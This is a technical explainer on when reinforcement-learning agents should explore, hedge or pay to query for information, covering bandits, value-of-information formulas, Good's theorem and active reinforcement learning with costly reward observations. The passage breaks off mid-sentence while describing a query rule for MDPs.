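# When to explore, hedge or ask: the value of information and the cost of queries in reinforcement learning

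## What does it mean to explore, hedge or ask?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) makes a series of decisions and learns from the results. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical score for them (the reward), and tries to maximize the total. Often it does not know what an action is worth, and then it has three options. It can explore, which means taking the uncertain action partly to learn from its outcome. It can hedge, which means taking an action whose result is acceptable under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, without trying to learn anything. Or it can ask, which means getting information beyond what the action's outcome reveals for free, from a source that has a cost per query or a limit on the number of queries.

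*Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of software that moderates short-lived messages in a chat service. The messages move too fast for a person to check each one beforehand, but only a person can accurately judge whether a message broke the rules, and each judgment costs money. Suppose the software encounters a new phrase that could be an insult or a private joke. To explore, it lets the message through and records whether anybody reports it. To hedge, it might hide the message behind a warning that the recipient can click away, which does little harm whether the phrase is an insult or a joke. To ask, it sends the message to a human moderator for a verdict.

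### Bandits, decision processes and regret

The simplest model is the bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent repeatedly chooses among actions ("arms") whose average rewards it does not know, and the setting stays the same whatever it chooses. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a website that chooses between banner ads. Each ad has an unknown chance of getting a click, and showing it to one visitor has no effect on the next.

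In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions yield rewards and also change the agent's state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. Moderation software that can suspend accounts faces an MDP, because a suspension changes who will be writing later messages. Software that can only pass or hide individual messages faces a contextual bandit, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes as a problem where the agent sees some context before each choice (here, the text of the message), but its choice has no influence on which context comes next.

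The horizon T is the number of decisions over which the agent's rewards are summed to give its return. The agent starts with a prior belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of each arm. After each outcome, it uses Bayes' rule to update this to a posterior belief. For arms that either succeed or fail, the update only requires counting successes and trials. If every success rate was equally likely under the prior, the expected success rate after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

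Russo and colleagues use three such arms. The agent has tried two of them a thousand times each and the third only five times. The table adds a plausible range for each arm. The two ends of the range are 95% confidence bounds, computed from the counts with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to differ from the true mean.

| Arm | Trials | Successes | Expected success rate | Plausible range | Probability of being the best arm |
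|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.44 | about 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.43 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.18 |

Regret is the return lost relative to always acting optimally. Computing it requires the true success rates, so it is more useful to the analyst than to the agent. If the true rates are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, an agent that plays arm 1 for the next 1,000 rounds can expect 600 successes, compared with 700 from arm 3. Its regret is 100, but it could not detect this loss from its own record. Researchers mostly care how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

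Where observing a reward costs something, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, add the bill to the regret:

Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c·Q_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward in round t, c is the query cost, and Q_t is 1 if the agent makes a query in round t and 0 otherwise. Fifty queries at a cost of 2 each add 100, which equals the loss from overlooking arm 3.

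### Chance and ignorance

Arm 1 still fails four times in ten after a thousand trials, and another thousand would not change that. With arm 3, the agent does not know the rate yet. Uncertainty due to chance, as with arm 1, is usually called aleatoric, and uncertainty due to ignorance, as with arm 3, is called epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the second question. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from little data and be quite unsure of that estimate.

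Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction matters to a decision maker because agents can often postpone a decision or act to reduce their uncertainty. Exploring and asking are actions of that sort, and they are useful only where there is ignorance to remove. Many Bayesians have argued that the distinction does not matter, because an agent that must act now should go by its expected reward, whatever the source of its uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that this may be true when the choice is forced.

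The line between chance and ignorance is less firm than the coin example suggests, because what looks like chance may be due to a missing feature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner has one feature and separate cleanly when it has a second. Something similar could easily happen in moderation, where the same words may be a joke between friends and an insult between strangers. Software that receives only the text would have to treat the difference as noise.

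An agent can collect plenty of data without reducing its uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. A hidden coin flip fixes the correct answer at one place, B, but all the training data comes from another place, A, where the answers are unrelated coin flips. A million observations at A leave the agent exactly as unsure about B as it was at the start, while one observation at B reveals the answer. In Young's noisy version, where an observation at B misleads one time in ten, the removable uncertainty stays at about 0.37 nats however much data arrives from A (a fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats), while ten observations at B reduce it to below 0.01 nats. Even if one in a thousand training observations does come from B, the agent still learns very little about B from a few hundred training observations.

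This example is artificial and comes from a preprint, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Content moderation is a plausible real case. Software that hides every message containing a certain phrase collects no reports about that phrase, however many other messages it handles. More of the same experience won't help, but deliberately letting a message with that phrase through might, as might asking a person. This is a good reason to distinguish asking from just gathering more data.

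### The standard rules

Murphy explains that an agent could in principle plan all of its learning by treating its belief as the state, which changes with every trial, and solving the resulting MDP. The solution balances learning and earning exactly, but the MDP is very large. For a bandit with K success-or-failure arms where observing an outcome costs money, Krueger and colleagues give the number of belief states as on the order of T^(2K), where T is the horizon. With three arms, a horizon ten times as long means a million times as many states, so in practice people use simpler rules.

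The simplest strategy is to be greedy and always play the arm with the highest expected reward. Russo and colleagues simulated this ten thousand times on arms with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the greedy agent did not always settle on the best arm. If the worst arm succeeds on its first two trials, its expected rate rises to 0.75 while the untried arms stay at 0.5, and the agent may never switch. Adding a few random trials helps, but some are wasted because they go to the hopeless arm 2 in the table above as often as to arm 3.

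Optimism means acting as if uncertain actions were as good as the evidence allows. The agent plays the arm whose plausible range has the highest upper end. In the table, that is arm 3, at 0.95. If arm 3 keeps succeeding only two times in five, its upper end drops below arm 1's after about 27 trials in total, and the agent goes back to arm 1.

Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from the agent's beliefs and acts in the way that would be best if it were true. In a bandit, the agent draws one success rate per arm from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of being played therefore equals the agent's probability that it is best, which is 82% for arm 1, almost zero for arm 2 and 18% for arm 3. The method dates from 1933 and was meant for clinical trials, but most researchers ignored it until this century.

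The standard formal version of hedging is maximin, which chooses the action whose worst plausible expected outcome is best. Here it picks arm 1, whose range starts at 0.56. If arm 3 had succeeded in four of its five trials, a greedy agent would have switched to it, but maximin would not, because the lower end of arm 3's range would have been only about 0.25.

### Kinds of query

Queries differ in what they reveal. A reward query reveals the reward of an action. For example, a human moderator scores how the software handled a message. In the version that Krueger and colleagues study, the agent gets the score immediately and can ask only about the action it has just taken. They describe both conditions as simplifications. People may be slow to answer, and sometimes it would be more useful to ask about a past or hypothetical action.

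An expert query reveals what an expert or mentor would do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build their model on this kind of query in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. When the agent asks, the mentor shows the action it would take on the current input, and the agent receives the payoff of that action. The query therefore informs the agent and also gets it through the present round as well as the mentor would have managed. However, it doesn't reveal how much is at stake. The software learns that the mentor would hide the message, but not how bad it would have been to show it.

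In a preference query, the agent asks which of two outcomes is better. People often find this easier than giving a number, but an ordering carries less information than a score. A moderator who prefers a hidden threat to a visible one, and a visible joke to a hidden one, has not yet indicated how many hidden jokes are as bad as one visible threat. Krueger and colleagues mention another form of feedback, used in Knox and Stone's 2009 framework TAMER, in which a human teacher's signal typically rates an action's long-run value rather than its immediate reward.

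Problems also differ in how they limit queries. In some, each query subtracts c from the return, and the agent may ask as often as it likes. In others, the agent has a budget of at most B queries, none of which reduces the return. Tucker and colleagues use this difference to distinguish their problem from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled and typically has a fixed labelling budget.

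Charging a price per query and setting a budget of queries lead to different decisions. Suppose an answer about today's message would raise the software's return by 1. If each answer costs 2, the software shouldn't ask, even if moderators are available. If it has a budget with queries to spare, it should ask, because unused queries are worth nothing at the end. Now suppose today's answer is worth 10, and a message tomorrow will probably raise a question whose answer is worth 50. At a price of 2, the software should ask both times, but if it has only one query left in its budget, it should save it for tomorrow. With a price, the agent compares the value of each answer with a known amount, and those comparisons determine how many queries it makes, whereas a budget sets the number in advance, so each question competes with those the agent might ask later.

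Plaut and colleagues use a looser limit than a fixed budget. They require the number of queries to grow more slowly than the horizon, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient over time. A limit equal to the square root of the horizon, for instance, would permit 100 queries in 10,000 rounds (1%) and 1,000 in a million rounds (0.1%).

### What the choice turns on

Whether an agent should explore, hedge or ask depends largely on whether trying an action reveals its worth, whether anyone can undo the effects of a bad trial, and how long the agent can use what it learns.

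Search engines and ad systems get free feedback from users' clicks. Moderation software has no comparable signal it can trust, and neither does a chatbot whose replies only a human assessor can judge. Feedback can also be partial. Russo and colleagues describe a commuter looking for the fastest route to work, who might time every stretch of road or only the whole trip. She learns something from each drive either way, but if she times only the whole trip, she cannot tell which stretch held her up. When a trial reveals nothing by itself, taking an uncertain action to learn from it is pointless unless the agent also pays to see the result, and optimism and Thompson sampling do not specify when to pay.

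An agent that explores must also be able to recover from its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that most learning theory assumes it can, either by treating actions as having no irreversible effects or by resetting the agent at the start of each episode. The usual standard of success, an average loss that shrinks towards zero, also allows a few enormous mistakes early on, which is tolerable for banner ads but not for a surgical robot or a driverless car. When one bad trial can do permanent harm, the agent has to hedge or ask, and it can hedge only if it already knows of an action that is acceptable whatever the truth turns out to be.

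The value of information also depends on how much time is left to use it. If arm 3 in the table pays 0.7, finding that out is worth 0.1 per remaining round, which comes to 1 over ten rounds and 100 over a thousand. If it pays only 0.4, twenty trials lose 4 in reward, so over a short horizon the possible gain is too small to justify the risk. A discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, works like a shorter horizon. By Murphy's rule of thumb, a factor of 0.95 per step corresponds to about 20 steps, so an agent that makes ten decisions a second has about two seconds to benefit from what it learns. The same reasoning applies when an agent must give up reward to get an answer. Krueger and colleagues observe that a bandit agent that declines to query has the same information one round later but less time to use it, so the value of an answer can only have fallen. Russo and colleagues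 illustrate the practical difference with advertising. A website can test a doubtful banner on a few visitors and use the result for all the rest, while a highway billboard may stay up for months and be seen by every driver who passes.

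## How much is an answer worth before acting on it?

Decision theorists price an answer by comparing two expected returns, one for an agent that chooses after hearing the answer and one for an agent that chooses now. Let θ stand for the unknown fact, such as whether a new phrase is an insult, and let u(a, θ) be the return from action a if θ is the truth. An agent that chooses now takes the action with the best average over everything θ might be. An agent that first learns θ exactly can take the best action for each case. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

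EVPI = E_θ[ max_a u(a, θ) ] − max_a E_θ[ u(a, θ) ]

Most real answers are less than perfect. A moderator can misjudge a phrase, and one more trial of a banner ad produces only a click or no click. The expected value of sample information covers these cases. Here the agent sees some observation y, updates its beliefs, and picks the action with the best expected return given y:

EVSI = E_y[ max_a E[ u(a, θ) | y ] ] − max_a E_θ[ u(a, θ) ]

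Neither formula subtracts the cost of the query. For an agent that incurs a cost to see its rewards, Krueger and colleagues give the resulting rule that it should query if the EVSI is larger than the query cost c. They credit EVSI to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). The other usual reference is Ronald Howard's article "Information Value Theory" (1966). Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) start from Howard's definition in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* to work out which stored memories a robot should retrieve when each one has a fixed cost, though they have not yet tested the full method.

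EVPI is often the easier of the two to calculate, and it is an upper bound on the value of an answer, because a noisy answer can't be worth more than the exact truth. If a question costs more than its EVPI, the agent can skip it without considering how reliable the moderator is.

### Free information and Good's theorem

For a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected utility, free information never has a negative expected value. The best-known proof is in a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out step by step. Let H_i be the hypotheses, E_k the possible results of an observation, and u_ij the utility of action j if H_i is true. Define

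f(j, k) = Σ_i P(H_i) P(E_k | H_i) u_ij,

which is the part of action j's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is k. An agent that acts now must take the same action whatever the result would have been, so the best it can get is max_j Σ_k f(j, k). An agent that looks first can choose separately for each result and gets Σ_k max_j f(j, k). Now let j* be the best single action. For every k, max_j f(j, k) is at least f(j*, k), and adding this up over all k gives the theorem.

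The agent that looks can always ignore what it saw and take j* anyway. The proof also shows that looking gains nothing exactly when the same action is best after every possible result, so an answer has value only if it could change the decision.

Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anybody should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell finds a forerunner of Good's result in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared a bettor with more information to one with less over a series of bets. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports a version of the result in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

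Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. The first is that the observation is free, which in practice has to mean that it takes no time or attention and costs no money. The observation must also leave the situation unchanged, with the same facts and the same actions available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. Software that holds a chat message until a moderator has reviewed it may have a milder version of this problem, since the conversation will have moved on by then.

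The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. An agent that expects to misread the evidence or act badly on it may have good reason to avoid it. The evidence need not be certain, however. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to agents whose observations only shift their probabilities.

The last assumption is that the agent weighs outcomes by the probabilities of states that its choice does not affect. Evidential decision theory instead weighs them by their probability given the choice, so an action counts as good if it would be good news, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem then fails. In his example, a tester has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone. A second box visibly holds $1,000. The player may look into the closed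 box before choosing, and he knows that the tester predicts well even for people who look. If he looks, he will take both boxes whatever he sees, and his taking both is evidence that the million is missing. He therefore declines the free look. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that use maximin, and free information can leave them worse off. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, regards the unqualified conclusion as clearly false and looks for the problem in the proof's presuppositions.

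*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how the value of information to language-model agents depends on when it arrives. The experiment removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it later, unasked, at a fixed point in the run. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. When the goal arrived 70% of the way through, the figure was 39%, because the agents had already made most of the choices it could have changed. When the missing item was a data source and it arrived 90% of the way through, success was 25%, compared with 33% without it. An ideal Bayesian agent would have ignored a useless message rather than do worse because of it. But the groups were small, with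 between 5 and 28 combinations of task and model, so the drop from 33% to 25% may just be noise.

### The same uncertainty at three different stakes

Suppose a new phrase starts to appear in the chat and the moderation software can show it or hide it. With probability p it is harmless, and every message shown earns 1. Otherwise it is an insult. The first message shown then costs L, a complaint arrives at once, and the software goes back to hiding the phrase, which pays 0. The phrase will appear n times. (The example and its numbers are invented for illustration.)

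Hiding the phrase throughout (hedging) returns 0, and showing it (exploring) has an expected return of pn − (1 − p)L. If the software asks a moderator who is always right, it shows the phrase only when that pays, and expects pn − c. Before its cost, the answer is therefore worth

pn − max(0, pn − (1 − p)L) = min(pn, (1 − p)L).

The first term, pn, is the gain lost by hedging, and the second is the loss risked by exploring. Without an answer, the software would choose the option with the smaller loss, so the answer saves it only that loss. The following three cases use p = 0.5.

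| Case | n | L | Hedge | Explore | Ask | Value of the answer | Best choice at c = 1 | Best choice at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 10 − c | 2 | ask | explore |
| B | 20 | 100 | 0 | −40 | 10 − c | 10 | ask | ask |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 − c | 0.5 | hedge | hedge |

The software is equally unsure about the phrase in all three cases, yet the answer is worth twenty times as much in B as in C. An agent that could ask only one question across the three cases would save it for B. An agent that asks whenever its uncertainty passes some threshold would treat all three the same. If a question costs 1, that agent would either ask in C, where the answer is worth less than 1, or fail to ask in B, where it is worth more.

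In this example, an answer is worth most when the agent is indifferent between exploring and hedging, which need not be at even odds. This happens at p = L/(n + L), where the answer is worth nL/(n + L). In case A, the peak value is 3.3, at a one-in-six chance that the phrase is harmless. In case B, it is 16.7, at a five-in-six chance. So at a price of 3, the software in case A should ask only if it puts the chance that the phrase is harmless between 15% and 25%. It should explore above that range and hedge below it. In case C, the peak value is 0.8, so at a price of 1 the software should never ask.

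A longer horizon makes an answer more valuable only up to a point. Even if the phrase in case A appeared a thousand times, the answer would still be worth just 2, because the software could learn the answer from a single trial at an expected loss of 2.

### Silent trials and unreliable answers

That cap depends on the complaint. If nobody complains and every insult shown costs L, trying the phrase teaches the software nothing. It can't tell when to stop, so without an answer its real options are to show all n messages or none. Showing them all yields n(p − (1 − p)L), and the answer is worth n · min(p, (1 − p)L). In case A, showing everything would now yield −30, so the software hedges if it can't ask. The answer is worth 10 instead of 2, so at a price of 3 the software asks where it used to explore. Cases B and C do not change, because there the software was already hedging. These results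 assume that the loss recurs. If the damage could occur only once, failing to see it would make no difference, because stopping afterward would gain nothing.

Suppose complaints work again, but the moderator is wrong with probability ε, whether the phrase is harmless or an insult. Software that follows the verdict shows a harmless phrase with probability 1 − ε and an insult with probability ε, so its expected return before subtracting the query cost is p(1 − ε)n − (1 − p)εL. If the moderator errs one time in ten, the answer is worth 0.8 in case A, 4 in case B and 0.25 in case C. With a query cost of 1, the software should stop asking in case A and explore instead.

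If the moderator errs one time in five, the answer is worth nothing in any of the three cases, because it never leads to a better choice. The verdict still moves the software's belief from 50% to either 80% or 20%. But in case A, a 20% chance of earning 20 outweighs an 80% chance of losing 4, so the software would show the phrase even after a warning. In case B, an 80% chance of earning 20 does not make up for a 20% chance of losing 100, so it would hide the phrase even after a reassurance. In case C, a reassurance only makes showing and hiding equally good.

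### Why judging one observation at a time fails

In case B, a moderator who errs one time in five can still be useful if the software can also ask a second, equally reliable moderator whose errors are independent of the first's. If both call the phrase harmless, the software's belief that it is harmless rises to 94%, and showing the phrase becomes worth the risk. The two verdicts together are worth 4.4, although either one alone is worth nothing. If each question costs 1 and the software asks the second only when the first verdict is favourable, the expected cost is 1.5. An agent that evaluates one question at a time won't ask even the first, because on its own that question costs 1 and is worth 0.

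Economists discuss this as a nonconcavity. The value of information is concave if each additional unit adds no more than the one before it, as with most goods. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information can break this pattern from the start. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain and extend the result in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. The original version assumes that there are finitely many states and signals, that the signals' probabilities change smoothly as information increases from none, and that the agent's best decision changes continuously from the one it would make uninformed. Under these conditions, the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. Free information is never harmful, so if more of it eventually becomes useful, its value must at some point rise at an increasing rate.

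*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that a weak signal barely changes an agent's beliefs, and that a small change in belief doesn't change the agent's choice unless the agent was already indifferent between options. Chade and Schlee note that agents who aren't indifferent will not buy information in small quantities, and that their demand for it can jump as the price falls.

There are exceptions. An agent that starts out exactly indifferent can gain from even a slight hint. An agent can also gain from a small amount of information if its signals are rare but conclusive, as when it asks a moderator who seldom replies but is never wrong when she does. Doubling her chance of replying doubles the value of asking her, even when that chance is close to zero. Whether value is concave therefore depends partly on how information is measured, and Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A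 (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that one natural measure makes its value concave everywhere.

For a learning agent, though, the practical unit of information is usually the observation. Suppose a known arm yields a reward of 0.5 per round and an uncertain arm has a success rate with a Beta(1, 3) distribution. An agent would hold this belief if it started with every rate equally likely and then saw two failures. The expected rate is 1/4. One success would raise it to 2/5 and two would raise it to 1/2, which only ties with the known arm, so one or two observations can't make the uncertain arm preferable. Three successes in a row would raise it to 4/7. This happens with probability 1/4 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.05, so three observations are worth 0.05 × (4/7 − 1/2), or 1/280, for each later round. The table gives the value over 1,000 later rounds if the agent fixes the number of observations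 in advance and making them uses up no rounds.

| Observations of the uncertain arm | Value over 1,000 later rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 8.7 |
| unlimited (exact rate known) | 15.6 |

If each observation subtracts 1 from the reward, an agent that makes five observations has a net gain of about 1, while an agent that values each observation separately makes none and misses whatever reward the arm might have given.

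The result is similar if the agent has to play the arm to observe it. Suppose the agent returns to the known arm at the first failure. It gives up 0.25 on the first trial, 0.1 on the second, which it reaches one time in four, and nothing on the third, so its expected loss is 0.275. The expected gain is 1/280 per later round, so the attempt is worthwhile if more than 77 rounds remain after the third trial. An agent that looks only one trial ahead will not try the arm even with a million rounds left.

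Krueger and colleagues describe a general problem for agents that incur a query cost to see rewards. One more data point usually doesn't change which arm looks best, so a greedy agent underestimates the value of information, often putting it at zero, and stops querying too early. They add that scoring each arm separately cannot solve the problem, because the right choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third.

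The value of observations also depends on how an agent divides them among the arms. With two copies of the Beta(1, 3) arm and three observations to spend, giving two to one copy and one to the other is worth nothing, while giving all three to one copy is worth 1/280 per round. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, studied how an experimenter with a fixed measurement budget should look for the best of several alternatives. They found that when many alternatives look identical, ignoring some of them completely is often better than measuring all of them equally. They also showed that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once the experimenter has measured every alternative often enough. Spreading observations thinly is therefore most harmful at the beginning, when a learning agent also has to decide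 whether an unfamiliar action deserves any attention.

### Two approximations

Researchers use two shortcuts to avoid planning for every possible sequence of observations. The knowledge gradient of an arm is the EVSI of observing it exactly once more, on the assumption that the agent then stops learning and plays whatever looks best:

KG_x = E[ max_j μ′_j | observe arm x ] − max_j μ_j

Here μ_j is the expected reward of arm j now, and μ′_j is its expected reward after the observation. If the agent's beliefs about the arms are independent normal distributions, the formula reduces to

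KG_x = s · [ φ(d/s) − (d/s) · Φ(−d/s) ],

where d is the distance between arm x's expected reward and the best of the others, s is the standard deviation of the change that one observation will make to arm x's expected reward, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. An arm scores highly if it is close to the lead or if a single observation could move it a long way. To decide whether an observation is worth its price, the agent multiplies the score by the number of rounds left.

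The knowledge gradient measures the value of only the next observation, so it is exactly zero for the Beta(1, 3) arm. With a normal belief of the same mean and variance, the formula above gives one observation a value of about 0.05 over 1,000 rounds, while the table puts three at 3.6. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) derives a performance guarantee for the rule, assuming that the value of information is submodular, meaning that an observation never adds more after others than it would have added before them. The Beta(1, 3) arm violates this condition because a third observation is useful only after the first two.

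A common fix is to value several observations in a row of the same arm together. Krueger and colleagues used such a multi-step knowledge gradient in their bandit experiments. They replaced the agent's beliefs about success-or-failure arms with normal approximations because they knew of no efficient way to compute the gradient for the exact beliefs. Strauss and colleagues address a related problem in robot memory, where two observations may be useful only together. Their proposed method would credit both actions that gathered them.

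The second shortcut replaces the next observation with the exact truth. Dearden, Friedman and Russell, in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998), applied it to problems with changing states. Ordinary Q-learning estimates a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the long-run return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. Dearden and colleagues keep a probability distribution over each Q-value instead of a single estimate. They then give each action a bonus equal to the expected gain from learning its Q-value exactly:

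Bonus(a) = E[ max(q_a − m_1, 0) ] if a is not the current favourite,

Bonus(a) = E[ max(m_2 − q_a, 0) ] if it is.

Here q_a is the unknown Q-value of action a, while m_1 and m_2 are the expected Q-values of the favourite and the runner-up. Every other action gets a bonus for the chance that it is really better than the favourite, and the favourite gets one for the chance that it is really worse than the runner-up. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of expected Q-value and bonus.

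For the Beta(1, 3) arm, learning the exact success rate is worth 1/64 per round. The bonus is positive even though the knowledge gradient is zero, so it gives the agent some reason to try the arm. However, the bonus is calculated as if one trial revealed the exact rate, when it reveals far less. If the agent counts the gain for every later round, then with more than 16 rounds left the bonus exceeds the 0.25 given up on a first trial, whereas the plan of up to three trials needed 77 rounds. The bonus is also calculated separately for each action, so it excludes the value of answers that are useful only in combination.

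Dearden and colleagues call their estimate myopic. A follow-up, *Model Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999), derives the distributions over Q-values from the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, but its estimate of the value of information is still myopic. In *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, the agent looks further ahead by simulating sequences of future actions and outcomes. It uses its current beliefs to choose which ones to simulate, which keeps the computation manageable. The paper reports better results than with the myopic bonus.

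## What changes when an agent must pay to see its reward?

In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees the reward from every arm it plays, so the only cost of information is the reward it gives up by playing an arm that looks worse. In active reinforcement learning, a model that Krueger and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2016, the agent chooses an action at each step and also decides whether to pay a query cost c to see the reward. Rewards that it doesn't pay to see still count towards its return. For example, if moderation software lets an insult through, the harm is the same whether or not a person later reviews the message.

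*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments in which having doctors evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point, evaluating another patient is no longer worth £5,000, but a standard bandit algorithm can't identify that point because the model doesn't include the doctors' fee.

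If the price of seeing a reward is zero, the agent faces an ordinary bandit. If the price is very high compared with any possible return, the agent should never pay and should rely on its prior. Krueger and colleagues also consider a price much larger than the differences between the arms. If the agent pays at all in that case, the reward it loses by playing worse arms while it learns is small compared with what it pays to see rewards, so its main aim should be to settle on the right arm at the end. An algorithm that is very good at avoiding losses while it learns is necessarily less reliable at picking the final arm, so a method for moderate prices has to compromise between the two.

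### Why the usual exploration rules never pay

Each action can be treated as having two versions, one paid and one unpaid. When the agent already knows the environment completely, the two versions differ only in the cost c, so an optimal agent never pays. Schulze and Evans show that all the standard exploration rules likewise never pay.

An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable plausible environment were the true one. In the earlier example with three arms, it chose arm 3, whose plausible range goes up to 0.95 after only five trials. If looking at the reward costs 0.1, the agent values arm 3 at 0.95 if it doesn't look and 0.85 if it does. It therefore plays the arm without looking and learns nothing, so the upper end of the range stays at 0.95 and the agent makes the same choice in every later round. Its expected reward is 0.43 per round from arm 3, compared with 0.60 from arm 1,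 so it would have done better by being greedy.

Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the best action is worse by c if the agent pays to see its reward, so it never pays. Its beliefs never change, and it keeps playing arm 3 in about 18% of rounds, for an average expected reward of 0.57.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't represent uncertainty, and the true Q-value of taking an action and paying to see its reward is always lower than that of taking the same action without paying. The learner therefore comes to avoid paying for every action, even when it would need many observations to find out which action is best. Occasional random exploration doesn't remove this tendency.

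All of these rules leave out the benefit of paying, which is that the agent may act differently later.

### Which rewards are worth seeing

In an MDP, the agent also has to decide where to query its reward. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small environments in which the agent knows where every action leads but doesn't know the rewards. In Late Fork, the agent has only one available action in each state until the last, where it chooses between two. In Early Fork, it chooses in the first state, and each branch then continues without further choices.

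In Late Fork, the agent should pay to see rewards only at the fork. It collects the earlier rewards whatever it does, so they add the same amount to every policy's return and don't affect which policy is better. With four shared steps and two final actions, seeing every reward once costs 6c, of which 4c is wasted. In Early Fork, each reward belongs to only one branch and affects which branch is better, so any of them may be worth seeing. Krueger and colleagues call a state unavoidable if the agent visits it under every policy, and give the opening position in chess as an example.

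An agent that asks about whatever it is least sure of would get Late Fork wrong, and so would one that tries to learn the whole reward function. The argument depends on an unavoidable reward revealing nothing about the others. If a moderator's verdict on the standard opening of a conversation also showed how strict she was in general, it could be worth requesting. Krueger and colleagues list such dependencies between rewards among the things an agent can exploit, although in their MDP experiments the agent's prior treats the rewards as independent.

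The agent sees where its actions lead without paying. Krueger and colleagues point out that an optimal agent will sometimes learn this before it learns anything about rewards, so that it can direct its queries better. For example, if suspended users always come back within the hour under a new name, the software can observe this for free and then has no reason to pay for a verdict on how much a week without them would be worth. But the rewards the agent earns during this early learning still count towards its return, and delaying queries leaves fewer episodes in which to use the answers.

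### Two rules of thumb

Bayes-optimal planning is out of reach for all but tiny problems, so Krueger and colleagues propose heuristics. For bandits, they suggest the mind-changing cost heuristic, which pays if and only if

c · m < α · (expected regret of committing now).

Here m is an estimate of how many paid observations in a row it would take for the runner-up's expected reward to catch up with the leader's. The left side is therefore the estimated bill for changing the agent's mind. The right side is the loss the agent expects if it plays the current leader for all the remaining rounds, multiplied by a tuning constant α. When the inequality holds, a standard bandit algorithm chooses which arm to play and observe. When it fails, the agent commits to the leader and never pays again. The estimate is

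m = max{ 1, ⌈ 2 · min_i ((T_i + 1) · Δ_i)² ⌉ },

where T_i is the number of times the agent has observed arm i, Δ_i is that arm's estimated gap to the leader, and the brackets round up.

In the example above, arm 3 has five observations and a gap of 0.17, which gives m = 3. Three more successes would raise its expected rate to 0.60, level with arm 1. (Arm 2, with 400 successes in 1,000 trials, would need about 80,000 observations.) The expected regret of committing to arm 1 is about 0.017 per remaining round. At a query cost of 2, three queries cost 6, so with α = 1 the agent pays if more than about 360 rounds remain. With α = 0.1, the value Tucker and colleagues used in their tests, it pays only if more than about 3,600 remain. Three successes in a row would happen about one time in eight and would only produce a tie, so the real cost of changing the agent's choice of arm is higher than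 6, which may be why a small α works well.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on bandits with 10,000 rounds, at query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better when the query cost changed, partly because two of the three alternatives ignored that cost. On a bandit with six arms, it did slightly better than an agent that stopped querying after a preset number of rounds and was much less sensitive to tuning.

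For MDPs, they propose to query the reward of action a in state s up to N times, with

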